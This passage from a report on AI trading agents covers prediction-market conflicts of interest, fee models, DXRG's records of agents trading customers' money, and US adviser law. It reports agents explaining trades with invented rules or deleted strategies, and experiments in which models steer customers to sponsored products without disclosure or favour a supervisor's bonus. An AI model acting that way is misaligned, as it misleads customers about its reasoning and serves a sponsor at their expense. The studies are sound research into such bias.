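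O'Boyle notes that Lopes Lara did not say whether "not profitable" counted salaries or only trades, and that she gave no figure for non-sports markets, which have fewer traders and where the desk may well have a larger share. O'Boyle also notes that Kalshi's filings with the federal regulator describe profit as the desk's purpose.

According to Josephson and the others, Kalshi offers market makers lower fees, different position limits and enhanced access. If the desk, Kalshi Trading, receives the same terms as outside market makers, it has an advantage over a customer's agent but not over those market makers.

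The 6% figure matters more than the dispute about profit. If the desk's share of customers' losses matched that figure, *a* would be about 0.06. On the $10,000 of volume in the first row of the table, the desk would make $18 and fees would bring in $100. So on sports, Kalshi probably has a much larger interest in how much its customers trade than in how badly they trade. But even an unprofitable desk has some interest in customers' losses, because it would lose less if they made worse trades.

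### What the plaintiffs must prove, and where the cases stand

Illinois law lets someone who loses $50 or more by gambling sue the winner to get the money back. Josephson and the others therefore have to prove that event contracts are gambling under that law and that Kalshi won their money. The second will be hard to prove if unrelated traders took the other side of most of their bets.

Their consumer-fraud claim depends on whether Kalshi misstated or left out something important and whether customers lost money as a result. The desk's profits hardly matter to the claim, and it doesn't matter whether Kalshi owed its customers a fiduciary duty.

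Fine print may not protect Kalshi from this claim. *The Expanding Role of Consumer Protection Laws in Prediction Markets Litigation*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes a case in which a court let customers challenge DraftKings' "risk-free" bets even though the terms explained the limits. The same court rejected a challenge to "no sweat" bets, considering the phrase mere sales talk. Slane's statement that "we are not the house" is more like "risk-free", because a customer could take it as a fact about who is on the other side of the trade.

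No court appears to have decided whether Kalshi misled customers about the desk. The New York suits are now a single case, which includes a suit that names Susquehanna as a defendant. The schedule that the judge approved in March, the *[Proposed] Stipulation to Consolidate Actions and Set Scheduling Deadlines* (2026), gave Kalshi until 5 May to ask for private arbitration and both sides until 25 June to finish arguing about it. Kalshi has to respond to the complaint only if the judge refuses arbitration, and then within 45 days. Steptoe's August overview reports no ruling. Perera (2026), in *Illinois Judge Sends Kalshi Gambling Suit To New York*, reports that an Illinois judge transferred a similar class action to New York in April, apparently the one that Josephson and the others brought.

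Courts have ruled on related cases, mostly on procedure:

- In March, a federal judge sent a suit to recover gambling losses from Kalshi, Robinhood, Webull and others back to an Ohio state court, according to Lotshaw (2026), in *Ohio Federal Judge Boots Kalshi Gambling Suit To State Court*.
- In July, an Illinois federal court dismissed a man's attempt to recover someone else's losses on Kalshi. Courthouse News Service's *Suit over someone else’s gambling losses flops* (2026) explains that he had not shown that the court had jurisdiction over Kalshi, or plausibly stated where and when the losses occurred.
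- On 25 November, a judge held that Robinhood's arbitration clause does not cover claims about sports event contracts, as Tupikova (2026), in *Robinhood Loses Bid to Arbitrate Sports Event Contract Suit*, reports. This may encourage Kalshi's customers, but Kalshi's contract is a different one.

New York State's $36 billion suit against Kalshi, filed on 31 July, alleges illegal gambling and does not concern the desk. Scannell (2026) reports in *New York judge urges Kalshi compromise on under-21 sports bets* that a judge declined in November to shut Kalshi down in the state but urged it to limit sports and culture bets by users under 21.

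### Robinhood's and Polymarket's arrangements

Robinhood has no such desk on its exchange, but its partner, Susquehanna, does the same job. In November 2025 the two companies announced a joint venture to buy MIAXdx, a small derivatives exchange, and turn it into a venue for prediction markets. It now operates as Rothera. O'Boyle reports that Susquehanna, which he describes as probably the largest outside market maker on Kalshi, also planned to trade on the new exchange.

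Susquehanna can therefore earn from both parts of the model, through its share of the exchange and through its own trades against customers. Robinhood earns fees as the broker and as a part-owner of the exchange. Unless the partners also share trading profits, Robinhood's *a* is zero. But the exchange needs a market maker to post prices all day, and Susquehanna will be more willing to do so if the customers are easy to beat. Robinhood also decides where its customers' orders go. Once its agents can trade event contracts, it could send their orders to this exchange, where Susquehanna is ready to take the other side.

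Polymarket may follow Kalshi. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Polymarket was recruiting an in-house team that could trade against its customers and had approached professional sports bettors, among others. If the team trades on Polymarket's blockchain venue, the company could publish the team's wallet addresses, and anyone could then calculate what the team wins. Nobody outside Kalshi can check Lopes Lara's statement about Kalshi Trading in this way.

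### Dealers that keep customers' trades

A dealer on the other side of a CFD or a retail currency trade can hedge by making the same trade with a bank or another dealer, so that it gets back whatever it pays a winning customer. Or it can keep the trade on its own books and win what the customer loses. The industry calls hedged trades the A-book and kept trades the B-book. Trades in opposite directions cancel out, so a dealer with one customer betting $10,000 on the euro and another betting $6,000 against it has only $4,000 to hedge or keep.

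Many dealers use each customer's trading record to decide whether to hedge that customer's trades. Suppose two customers each trade $10,000 and pay a 1% fee, built into the price. Before fees, one loses 3% and the other gains 1%. A dealer that hedges both customers' trades earns $200 in fees. If it hedges neither, it earns $400, because it also wins $300 from one customer and pays $100 to the other. If it hedges only the winner's trades, it earns $500, less the cost of hedging.

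This sorting removes the dealer's reason to obstruct winning customers, since the dealer can pass their trades on. But it also makes losing customers the most valuable, so the dealer will want more of them. An agent could make the sorting easier. If the dealer's platform hosts the agent, the dealer may be able to read the customer's instructions and predict the results before the first trade, instead of waiting for months of losses.

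American rules require retail currency dealers to warn customers that the dealer makes money when the customer loses money. Some dealers have kept this conflict of interest after promising to avoid it. FXCM, then a large American currency broker, told customers that its "No Dealing Desk" service passed their trades to independent market makers. In February 2017, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission found that FXCM had an undisclosed interest in the market maker that received most of these trades. That market maker paid FXCM roughly 70% of its profits from them. FXCM paid a $7 million penalty and gave up its American registration.

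In the model, *a* was therefore about 0.7 on every trade this market maker took, although FXCM did not own it. A ban on affiliated desks based only on ownership would not have covered the arrangement. Anyone assessing Rothera or a similar venture would need to see its profit-sharing contracts as well as its shareholder list.

### Other ways to pay for an agent

A flat subscription removes the vendor's incentive to make the agent trade more. The vendor gets $10 a month however often the agent trades and whether the trades win or lose. Its main flaw is that it is expensive for small accounts. On $1,250, roughly the average in Robinhood's agentic accounts, $10 a month comes to 9.6% a year, and one of its add-ons, at $30 a month, comes to almost 29%.

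A subscription also gives the vendor a reason to keep the customer interested, because an agent that correctly finds nothing worth buying for three months will look like a waste of money. If the vendor pays for the tokens, it saves money by using a cheaper model or limiting how much the agent reasons. A subscription aligns interests only if it replaces the platform's fees on each trade. If the customer pays both, the platform still earns more when the customer trades more.

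A fee based on the account's balance, such as 1% a year, has the advantage that the vendor earns less after the customer loses. But it gives the vendor a reason to discourage withdrawals, and on a $1,250 account it brings in only $12.50 a year, which may not cover the cost of running the model.

A vendor that takes a share of profits can earn money even when its customers as a group gain nothing. This fee seems to align interests best because each customer pays only after making money, but every trade on a zero-sum venue has a winner. Suppose 1,000 customers of one vendor pair off, and the two customers in each pair bet $100 against each other at even odds. The vendor takes 20% of the 500 winners' gains and collects $10,000, although the other 500 customers lost as much as the winners gained. Even when customers trade only with outsiders, the vendor shares their gains and none of their losses,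 so it does better if the agent takes large risks. American law largely stops investment advisers from charging such fees to clients who are not wealthy.

Hedge funds often use a high-water mark, under which the manager earns no performance fee until the account passes its previous peak. A high-water mark would stop a vendor from charging a customer for winning back earlier losses, but the vendor would still collect the $10,000 from that first round of bets.

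The vendor could instead take 20% of each gain and refund 20% of each loss. In the example, its refunds would equal its fees, and if its customers lost money as a group, it would lose money too. Only a vendor whose agent regularly wins money from traders who aren't its customers could stay in business on such a fee, so few are likely to offer it. Any that did would need enough capital to pay the refunds when thousands of copies of its agent make the same mistake on the same day.

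## How trading agents behave with customers' money

The fullest public record of AI agents trading for customers comes from DX Research Group (DXRG), a company that ran two groups of them in 2026. The first group traded real cryptocurrency, and the second mostly traded imaginary money at live prices. Most customers lost in both. DXRG's own staff wrote both accounts. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, April 2026) covers the first group, and *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, September 2026) covers both groups.

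### Real money on a market built for agents

From 26 February to 18 March, 3,505 people put ether, a cryptocurrency, into accounts that only an agent could trade. Customers could change the agent's settings, pause it or withdraw unused ether, but they could not choose the trades. The agents bought and sold 12 memecoins, which are tokens with no business behind them. Every agent used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model, which checked each account about every five minutes and then bought, sold or did nothing.

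Each swap cost 2.3%, so a token's price had to rise by about 4.8% for an agent to break even on buying and reselling it. The median account kept 49.2% of its value, and 16.2% of accounts made a profit. Customers as a group did far better than the typical account, withdrawing 92% of the ether they had deposited. Either a few accounts did very well or some large depositors left much of their ether unused.

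The venue's rules make these losses hard to compare with losses elsewhere. From time to time DXRG eliminated the token with the lowest market value, used the money behind it to buy the leading token, and compensated the holders from a reserve. Nobody traded the same tokens by hand, so there is no way to tell whether people would have done better.

The agents often moved together. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents could not send each other messages, but they all read the same prices, and each purchase made FEET look more popular to the next agent. They also sold together. In one rush out of a token called POOPCOIN, agents made 438 sales a median of 9.5 seconds apart. Yet 92.9% of all trades took place in five-minute windows when agents were both buying and selling the same token, so customers with the same model were in effect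 trading against each other and paying 2.3% each time.

### Perpetual futures, mostly on paper

From June to August, DXRG ran agents that traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid. Customers created between 500 and 600 of them, of which about 100 were active at any time. Most accounts started with an imaginary $10,000, though a few customers used real money. Barton and colleagues compare the agents with retail traders on the same exchange in mid-August:

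| | DXRG's agents | Retail traders |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades that made money (four days) | 41% | 50% |
| Median return on a completed trade (four days) | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Accounts ahead (one week) | 15% | 53% |
| Trades that bet on a rising price | about 78% | about 60% |

These windows are short, and a falling market would have hurt the agents more because they bet on rising prices more often. The longer record, from 8 June to 26 July, is no better. No customer was ahead on 12 July. If every trade is charged the same 0.055% fee, the agents lost $217,000 over the whole period, most of it imaginary money. Without fees they would have lost $148,000, so bad trades account for about two thirds of the loss.

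The comparison has flaws that bias it in opposite directions. The retail traders came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may leave out people who lost their money and quit. The simulated accounts paid no funding, always traded at the quoted price however large the order, and closed failing positions later than the real exchange would have, so the agents would probably have done worse with real money.

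DXRG has a commercial reason to conclude that the software around a model, which it builds, matters more than the model. It had much less reason to publish that its customers lost money, so those figures are easier to believe. The results may not apply to other models. All the memecoin agents ran on one model, and 86 of the 91 futures agents active when DXRG checked in July ran on another inexpensive model, Qwen3.7-plus.

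### Sliders, lists and automatic orders

DXRG's main finding is that the agents' behaviour depended less on the strategies customers wrote than on the controls, the information displayed and how the software handled orders.

Customers in both groups had five sliders, each running from 1 to 5. Among the memecoin agents, moving the activity slider from lowest to highest raised the share of checks that ended in a trade from 2.8% to 16.8%. With a check every five minutes, that is an increase from 8 trades a day to 48. Among the futures agents, each step on the risk slider added about 0.4 to the leverage, so an agent might go from 5 times its stake to 5.4 times.

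Customers' written instructions still had some influence. If customers named a specific leverage, the futures agents followed it closely. If they asked for frequent trading, the futures agents traded more often than the slider allowed, while the memecoin agents stayed near the slider's setting. Both products used the same sliders, so the difference came from DXRG's software. A customer who sets activity to 1 but writes a strategy that calls for frequent trading can't know which instruction the agent will follow.

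The clearest evidence concerns the list of nine contracts that DXRG's software showed each futures agent: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded. The agent could also trade about 90 others. The third- and fourth-biggest gainers tend to be similar, so an agent that chose on merit would pick them about equally often, but the agents picked the third 290 times and the fourth 160 times. Barton and colleagues estimate that being on the list made an agent 1.75 times as likely to choose a contract, after allowing for the general decline in picks further down the ranking. The list did not lead the agents to good trades. When they bought after a sharp rise, the price had risen by an average of 1.4% over the previous four hours and showed no clear movement over the next four.

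The agents also did not adjust leverage for how much each price tended to move. With leverage of 5, a 1% fall in price costs the customer 5% of the stake. The median agent used leverage of 5 on both the calmest sixth of positions and the most volatile sixth, where prices moved 5.7 times as much. A typical hourly move was therefore worth about 1.5% of the stake on the calmest positions and almost 9% on the most volatile. Liquidations, in which the exchange closes a position because the stake is nearly gone, rose from 0.7% of the calmest positions to 4.3% of the most volatile. They made up 3.2% of positions overall but 74% of gross losses.

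Making an agent state the risk of liquidation did not help. In 45% of new positions, the agent wrote down how far the price could move before liquidation, then took a position of the usual size. Those positions were liquidated 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the rest.

Automatic orders worked better. Barton and colleagues tested a pair of orders that close a position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. Applied to the agents' actual positions, the orders improved results by an average of 0.39% of position size, or about $20 on $5,000. Around 60% of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. The orders reduced losses, but none of the 16 exit rules tested clearly made money. The protection also has to work every time. Over one 48-hour period, an error left 24 of 35 new positions without these orders.

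An agent's explanations are a poor guide to how it behaves. One futures agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that the customer had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. In early tests of the memecoin agents, 57% of sell decisions cited rules that nobody had written. DXRG cut this to 3% before launch, but invented claims still appeared in 13.3% of trades at the start of live trading and in 6.1% by the end. In a separate test, described in Barton and colleagues' April paper, DXRG swapped token names and kept the market data the same. Models chose tokens with animal names more often, but cited the market data to explain their choices.

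### What a vendor can do with the defaults

A vendor that earns money on each trade can therefore increase trading without telling its agent to trade too much. It can set the activity slider to 4 when a customer opens an account. It can fill the list of "most traded" contracts with cheap longshots, which can earn it more in fees, or with contracts from an exchange it partly owns. By DXRG's estimate, a contract that gets 100 trades just below the cut-off would get about 175 if it were moved onto the list. Someone who read all the vendor's instructions to the model would find nothing disloyal in them.

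The wording of instructions also affects how agents behave, in ways that are hard to judge from outside. When DXRG moved the sentence about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph of its instructions to the first, the share of agents' reasoning that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. In tests, fees were then the main reason for 32.5% of decisions not to trade. DXRG considered this a fault and called it "fee paralysis". It rewrote the instructions to compare the fee with the tokens' typical daily price moves of 10% to 50%, and the share of decisions not to trade that were mainly due to fees fell below 10%.

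Barton and colleagues say they wanted agents to take fees seriously without fixating on them, a reasonable aim. But the median account later lost half its value, while an account that never traded would have kept all its ether. In hindsight, the agents' earlier reluctance to trade looks wiser than it did in testing. A vendor could make the same edit purely to raise its fee income, and the text would look identical.

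DXRG also raised the fee on its simulated accounts from 0.045% to 0.145% per trade on 22 June, and later cut it to 0.055%. At 5x leverage, opening and closing a position cost 1.45% of the customer's stake at the 0.145% rate and 0.55% at the 0.055% rate.

The choice of model may matter less than customers expect. DXRG gave three leading models 416 recorded situations from its futures platform and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. The full test cost $8.25 with Qwen3.7-plus and $203.61 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Claude was more consistent. When asked the same question again, it changed its choice in 35% of cases, while the Qwen models changed theirs in 90% or more. These were replays, and the models might differ over longer periods. On this evidence, though, a customer who pays for a more expensive model can expect more consistent decisions but not higher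 profits.

A vendor can use the same controls for the customer's benefit. It can reduce leverage automatically when prices are volatile, attach protective orders to every position and start the activity slider at 1. Barton and colleagues describe the first two as cheap to build, and neither needs a better model.

### Do language models favour a sponsor?

Defaults can bias an agent even if its model is impartial. Several experiments test whether the models themselves favour the company that deploys them. They involve flights, shopping, company budgets and negotiations, not trading, and many of the models are no longer current. The experiments show that a conflict of interest can change a model's advice, but they don't measure how often this happens to customers of trading agents.

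Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models the role of booking assistant for a travel site. The instructions asked each model to give priority to sponsoring airlines but did not require it. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

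In another test, customers asked to book a particular airline, and many models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway. They did not lie about the flights, but in 65% of cases on average, they did not say that the alternative was sponsored. A trading agent could likewise describe a contract accurately without mentioning that the agent's vendor owns the exchange.

A customer who pays double for a flight is no better off if the model was only following instructions. That may be what happened, since the size of the commission barely affected the recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) repeated part of the experiment with GPT-3.5. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. The model seems to have followed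 the hint when the customer could afford it, without calculating what the company would earn. Most of the models also gave richer customers worse advice, which would be a flaw in an agent that manages savings.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) studied the questions a shopping assistant asks before another model recommends a product. Telling the assistant that the platform would benefit from one product changed nothing in 40 cases. But ordering it to ask only about that product's strengths raised the share of sponsored choices from 40% to 70%, even though the recommending model did not know the sponsor. A trading agent might similarly ask new customers whether they prefer big payouts or quick results, but never how much they can afford to lose. Li's test used invented products and customers, and only four product categories, all built on the same template.

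Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, measured a smaller effect in simulated travel agents. One model, told to maximise commission, wrote sales messages to a second model playing the traveller. A fixed formula turned the traveller model's impressions into a decision to accept or refuse, and the message could shift the offer's perceived value by at most 5% of the traveller's budget. Compared with a plain statement of the facts, the sales messages raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points with one traveller model and 3.5 points with another. The second increase was not statistically significant in 143 cases, but a larger sample later showed a significant increase of 3 points. Liu tested only borderline offers, where a small push could change the decision, so the average effect over all offers would be lower.

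People are susceptible as well. Liu summarises an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose e-books, a fifth of them sponsored. Those who talked to a persuasive AI chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time, compared with 22.4% of those using an ordinary search page, and most didn't notice the steering. Li adds that the experiment found no significant difference in how many people preferred their book to a dollar, so the steering may not have harmed them much. By contrast, a trader steered to a worse price always loses by it.

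A model may lean towards someone's interests without being told to. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut an investment. The documents mentioned that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if profits reached a target. Some models were told that they reported to the chief executive, and others to the board or an outside auditor. All were told to be objective.

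When the bonus was at risk, models recommended larger cuts. The increase was 8.1% of the budget for models reporting to the chief executive, 4.3% for those reporting to the auditor, and 3.5% for those reporting to the board. The difference between the chief executive and the auditor could be chance (p = 0.065), but the difference is clearer when the auditor and board are combined (p = 0.027). In a follow-up, models responded more strongly to their own supervisor's bonus than to another executive's, and they showed no such response when the investment could not affect the bonus. Three of the eight models showed no significant bias.

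The effect is modest, but a trading agent is in a similar situation. Its instructions may name the company it works for, and its documentation may describe how that company earns fees. A cautious vendor would not give the agent information about the vendor's own revenue.

### Remedies for sponsor bias

Telling a model to be loyal is the easiest remedy, but it is unreliable. When Wu and colleagues instructed models to serve only the customer, many improved, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often did the reverse and recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Maier and colleagues found that a similar instruction reduced GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%. In an experiment by So and Imas, some changes to the instructions helped, but a general disclosure of the conflict did not remove the bias.

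Customers did better when they asked for something specific. Maier and colleagues added a short request to the customer's message, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open models and from 53% to zero across two from OpenAI. The table may have contributed little to this drop, since asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table cut the rates to 2.4% and 6.5%, respectively.

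This remedy would only partly work for trading. A customer could ask an agent to compare the full cost of the same contract on every venue and use the cheapest, which would counter a vendor's preference for its own exchange. But a table can't show which contract is worth buying, because nobody knows a contract's true value in advance. The remedy also works only if the customer knows what to ask. In another of Maier and colleagues' tests, a customer described money troubles to an assistant sponsored by payday lenders. The two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 95.8% of theirs.

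Developers can also train a model to be loyal. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to protect the person they act for when dealing with outsiders. In negotiations, a second model tried to infer the customer's private information, such as the most they would pay, from each reply. The training rewarded replies that advanced the customer's aim and penalised those that revealed private information. In other exercises, the model had to choose the right option despite fabricated endorsements or false urgency.

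Training reduced leaks by 31 to 44 percentage points in the two larger models and by a similar amount in the smallest. It also raised the accuracy of decisions by up to 29 points. Prompting the same models to be loyal gave inconsistent results. This kind of training could stop a trading agent from revealing a customer's price limit or believing a planted rumour about a token. It was not designed to stop an agent from favouring its own vendor, and Huang and colleagues did not test for that. A vendor could in principle use the same method to train an agent to protect the vendor.

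### Would customers trade better without an agent?

Most people who trade on prediction markets by themselves lose money, largely because they buy late and at poor prices. An agent only needs to do better than its customer, and in some ways that should be easy. It can wait all night for a good price, check the fee before each order and close a losing position without regret. Some of DXRG's data support this. Futures positions that the agents held for over a day had a median return of 0.23%, while those held for less than an hour lost 0.15%.

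Careful customers also did better. Barton and colleagues report that memecoin customers who gave concrete instructions, such as when to sell, were 4.2 times as likely to make a profit as those who asked the agent to pick winners. Of the 87 who never used the chat and relied on the sliders and strategy form, 41% made a profit. DXRG did not assign people to one method or the other, so the careful customers may simply have had better judgement.

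The direct comparison on Hyperliquid still favours people, and a smaller test shows how an agent can choose better trades than a random program and still lose more money. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed four events from Kalshi, including fees, and gave each trader $1,000 per event. An agent running GPT-4.1 nano, a small and now outdated model, lost $110.62 in total, or 2.77%, while a program that traded at random lost $5.13. The agent's trades were slightly better, losing 5.3 cents a contract compared with 6.2 cents for the random program. But it traded 2,077 contracts, 25 times the random program's 83, even though it had been told that fees were high and that it should be conservative. A simple rule that bought after unusual price falls and sold after unusual rises gained 1.67%, nearly all of it on one Bitcoin event. Four events are too few to rank the strategies.

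Live trading benchmarks have produced better results. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested several agents for two months with simulated portfolios, using live prices for two shares and two cryptocurrencies. The best result on Tesla was a 40.8% gain, with smaller swings than the share itself, but buying and holding the share would have gained 46.9%. The formula for the agents' returns also deducts no trading costs. Qian and colleagues conclude, as DXRG did, that an agent's design matters more than its model. However, changing the model in one agent reduced its gain on Tesla from 40.8% to 10.6%.

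An agent's results should be compared with the customer's own trading only if the customer would have traded anyway. An agent also attracts people who lacked the time or confidence to trade, and their results should be compared with keeping the money. A vendor could measure both effects by offering its agent to a random half of the customers who ask for one and comparing the total gains and losses of each half.

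### Why good forecasts may not make money

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie, down from 20 in spring 2025. These results seem like a good reason to let an agent trade event contracts.

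But a forecast is profitable only if it is better than the market price by more than the cost of trading. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening and the contract is on sale for 51 cents. An agent that knows the true odds pays 52.75 cents, including Kalshi's fee, for something worth 60, and expects to make 7.25 cents. If other traders have the same model, they will buy every contract on offer at 58 cents or less, because 58 cents plus the fee is just under 60. An agent that arrives a minute later finds contracts at 59 cents, which cost 60.7 with the fee, so it can no longer make money from the same accurate forecast.

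The agent must also decide how far to trust its own forecast when it differs from the market's. If the agent puts the probability of an event at 60% and the market price implies 50%, and both have been equally reliable, the best estimate is about 55%. The expected profit after costs from buying at 51 cents then falls from 7.25 cents to 2.25. If the market's estimate should get three quarters of the weight, the combined estimate is 52.5% and the trade loses money on average. An agent that ignores the market's estimate will be most inclined to trade when its own forecast is most wrong, because a large error looks like a large expected profit.

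Forecasting contests do not test how an agent handles customers' money. They reward accuracy, so an entrant who copied a good market's prices would score well, but a trader who used those prices as its forecasts would never find anything worth buying.

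## Whether an AI trading agent is a tool, a broker or an adviser

A vendor that sets bad defaults may owe no duty to customers who lose money because of them. Under American law, most duties in this field depend on a firm's legal status, such as broker or investment adviser. Neither regulators nor courts appear to have decided which status fits a firm that sells or hosts a trading agent.

### Software cannot owe a duty

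An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, treats agency as a relationship between persons. Section 1.04 limits persons to individuals, organisations, governments and other entities that can hold rights and owe obligations. Its 2006 commentary classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in unexpected ways.

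Any duty therefore falls on a person or firm, but it is hard to decide whose tool the agent is. The customer uses it to trade, while Robinhood uses its in-app agent to provide a service, much as a bank uses software to approve loans. If the agent is the customer's tool, the firm has only supplied it. If it is the firm's tool, the firm is using software to trade for the customer and should owe the same duties as if an employee chose the trades.

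A firm becomes the customer's legal agent, with a duty of loyalty, if both agree that it will act on the customer's behalf and under the customer's control. The label they use is not decisive, so a firm can't escape this status merely by denying it in a contract. But the contract can limit what the firm has agreed to do, so a broker that agrees only to execute orders is not responsible for choosing them.

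Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog after Robinhood's launch in May, say the adviser could be the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it, or the firm that licenses it to customers. They think the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may settle the question case by case through enforcement. A company whose general-purpose model is also sold for coding and cooking can fairly argue that it is not in the business of investment advice. That argument is weaker if the company advertises the model as a portfolio manager.

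### The tests for shares and other securities

A broker is someone whose business is carrying out securities trades for other people, according to *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) by the law firm Debevoise. The firm thinks the developer or operator of a tool that places trades for others could meet this definition, depending on what the tool does. Robinhood's brokerage arm is already registered as a broker, so the open question for Robinhood is whether it is also an adviser.

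An investment adviser is someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. This includes those who deliver the advice through software. The SEC has long regulated robo-advisers, which use algorithms to choose customers' portfolios, as investment advisers.

Brokers also give advice, but Congress excluded them from the definition of an adviser if the advice is "solely incidental" to their brokerage business and they receive no "special compensation" for it. In 2019 the SEC explained that advice is solely incidental if the broker gives it in connection with its main business of executing trades. Unlimited discretion over an account does not qualify, but limited discretion can, such as choosing when to execute an order or buying securities within specific parameters that the customer has set.

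Robinhood's sample instruction to buy $100 of ROAR after each 2% fall is well within those limits. Its sample instruction about little-known companies in the AI supply chain fits them less well, because the customer names a theme but no shares, amounts or dates.

Robinhood tells customers that when an agent places orders, "all investment decisions are yours". This may not help it much, because in securities law investment discretion includes deciding what to buy or sell even if someone else, such as the customer, is responsible for those decisions.

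The condition about special compensation could also matter. If Robinhood charges customers only the developer's price for tokens, it can argue that they are paying for computing. A mark-up, or a subscription marketed on the agent's stock picks, would look more like payment for advice.

A separate exclusion protects publishers. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that Christopher Lowe could publish investment newsletters without registering as an adviser, even though he had lost his registration after convictions that included taking a client's money. The exclusion applied because the newsletters gave every subscriber the same disinterested commentary and appeared regularly rather than in response to market events. An agent that reads a customer's holdings and acts when a price falls differs from such a newsletter in both respects.

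Publishers can also lose the exclusion by linking their advice to customers' accounts. In 2006 the SEC brought a case against Weiss Research, whose subscribers could arrange for brokers to place the newsletters' trades automatically. The SEC found that Weiss was acting as an unregistered adviser.

A broker owes the duties of Regulation Best Interest when it makes a recommendation, even if it is not an adviser. The SEC has no exact definition of "recommendation", but it considers whether a reasonable person would see the message as a call to action and whether it would influence an investor to trade a particular security. The more closely the firm tailors the message to the customer, the more likely the message is to count as a recommendation.

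In 2001 the brokers' self-regulatory body, now called FINRA, gave examples of when a broker's website makes a recommendation. A search tool that sorts shares by the customer's own criteria does not count. A broker does make a recommendation if its tool takes the customer's goals and risk tolerance and returns a list of shares to buy, or if it studies a customer's past activity to suggest particular trades. An AI agent can do all of these in one conversation, so the broker's duties could change from one message to the next.

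An AI agent that trades without asking may never send the customer a call to action. When human brokers choose trades for a customer, regulators have treated those trades as implicit recommendations. Otherwise, a broker with more control over a customer's money would owe that customer less.

### Event contracts, perpetuals and offshore venues

Regulation Best Interest covers only securities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates most event contracts and perpetual futures sold on American exchanges. Its equivalent of an investment adviser is a commodity trading adviser, someone in the business of advising others, for compensation or profit, on trading futures, swaps and similar contracts.

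Three of the exceptions could matter for AI agents:

- A futures commission merchant, the kind of broker that holds customers' money for derivatives trading, is not a commodity trading adviser if its advice is solely incidental to its business.
- An adviser with no more than 15 clients in a year need not register if it does not present itself to the public as a commodity trading adviser.
- An adviser need not register if it neither tailors its advice to particular clients nor directs their accounts. Directing an account means having authority to make trades without the client's specific approval.

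Robinhood sells event contracts through a subsidiary that is a futures commission merchant, so it could claim the first exception. That exception has no condition about special compensation, and the CFTC does not seem to have published anything like the SEC's 2019 view on discretion. So if Robinhood lets its agents trade event contracts, it may have a better argument that it is not an adviser when they trade on that zero-sum venue than when they trade shares.

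A firm that sells only software can't rely on that exception, and *CFTC v. Vartuli*, decided by a federal appeals court in 2000, suggests that it may well be an adviser. The defendants sold a program called Recurrence that told users when to buy and sell currency futures, and their advertisements told users to follow its signals without second-guessing them. The court held that the seller was a commodity trading adviser, even though every buyer got the same program. It rejected a free-speech defence because users were meant to obey the signals mechanically, as commands. Unlike an AI trading agent, Recurrence needed a person to place the order.

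The customer's protection therefore depends on what the agent buys:

| What the agent trades | Adviser status that may apply | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, and options on them | Investment adviser | Brokers' incidental advice |
| Event contracts and perpetual futures on American exchanges | Commodity trading adviser | Futures merchants' incidental advice; no Regulation Best Interest |
| Bitcoin bought outright | Usually neither | Customers rely on agency law, fraud rules and state law |
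| Contracts on offshore or blockchain venues | Commodity trading adviser, if the customers are American | The vendor may be abroad or hard to identify |

Some products are hard to place in the table. In September, Robinhood announced "earnings contracts", which will let customers trade on companies' key figures. Congress gave the SEC authority over swaps on events that directly affect a single company's finances, so some earnings contracts could be securities even though they look like weather contracts to a customer. If New York and other states persuade the courts that sports contracts are gambling rather than swaps, an agent that picks them may be advising on neither securities nor derivatives.

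Offshore venues raise problems of enforcement as much as definition. In a 2022 settlement with the CFTC, Polymarket agreed to close its blockchain venue to Americans, but an agent that trades there needs only a funded wallet and a connection that appears to come from an allowed country. CFTC chairman Michael Selig has told his staff to clarify the rules for crypto perpetuals and specify when developers of software that never holds customers' money must register, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Chair Details Plan to "Future Proof" Derivatives Markets*.

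### Robinhood's case that hosting is not advice

According to Roberts, Robinhood compares acting on an agent's suggestions to acting on something the customer got from the internet or a friend. The comparison with a friend is weak because two of the three parts of the legal definition of an adviser are being paid and giving advice as a business, and neither applies to a friend. A website is a closer comparison, but websites normally aren't treated as advisers because their advice is impersonal, whereas Robinhood's agents can read the customer's portfolio.

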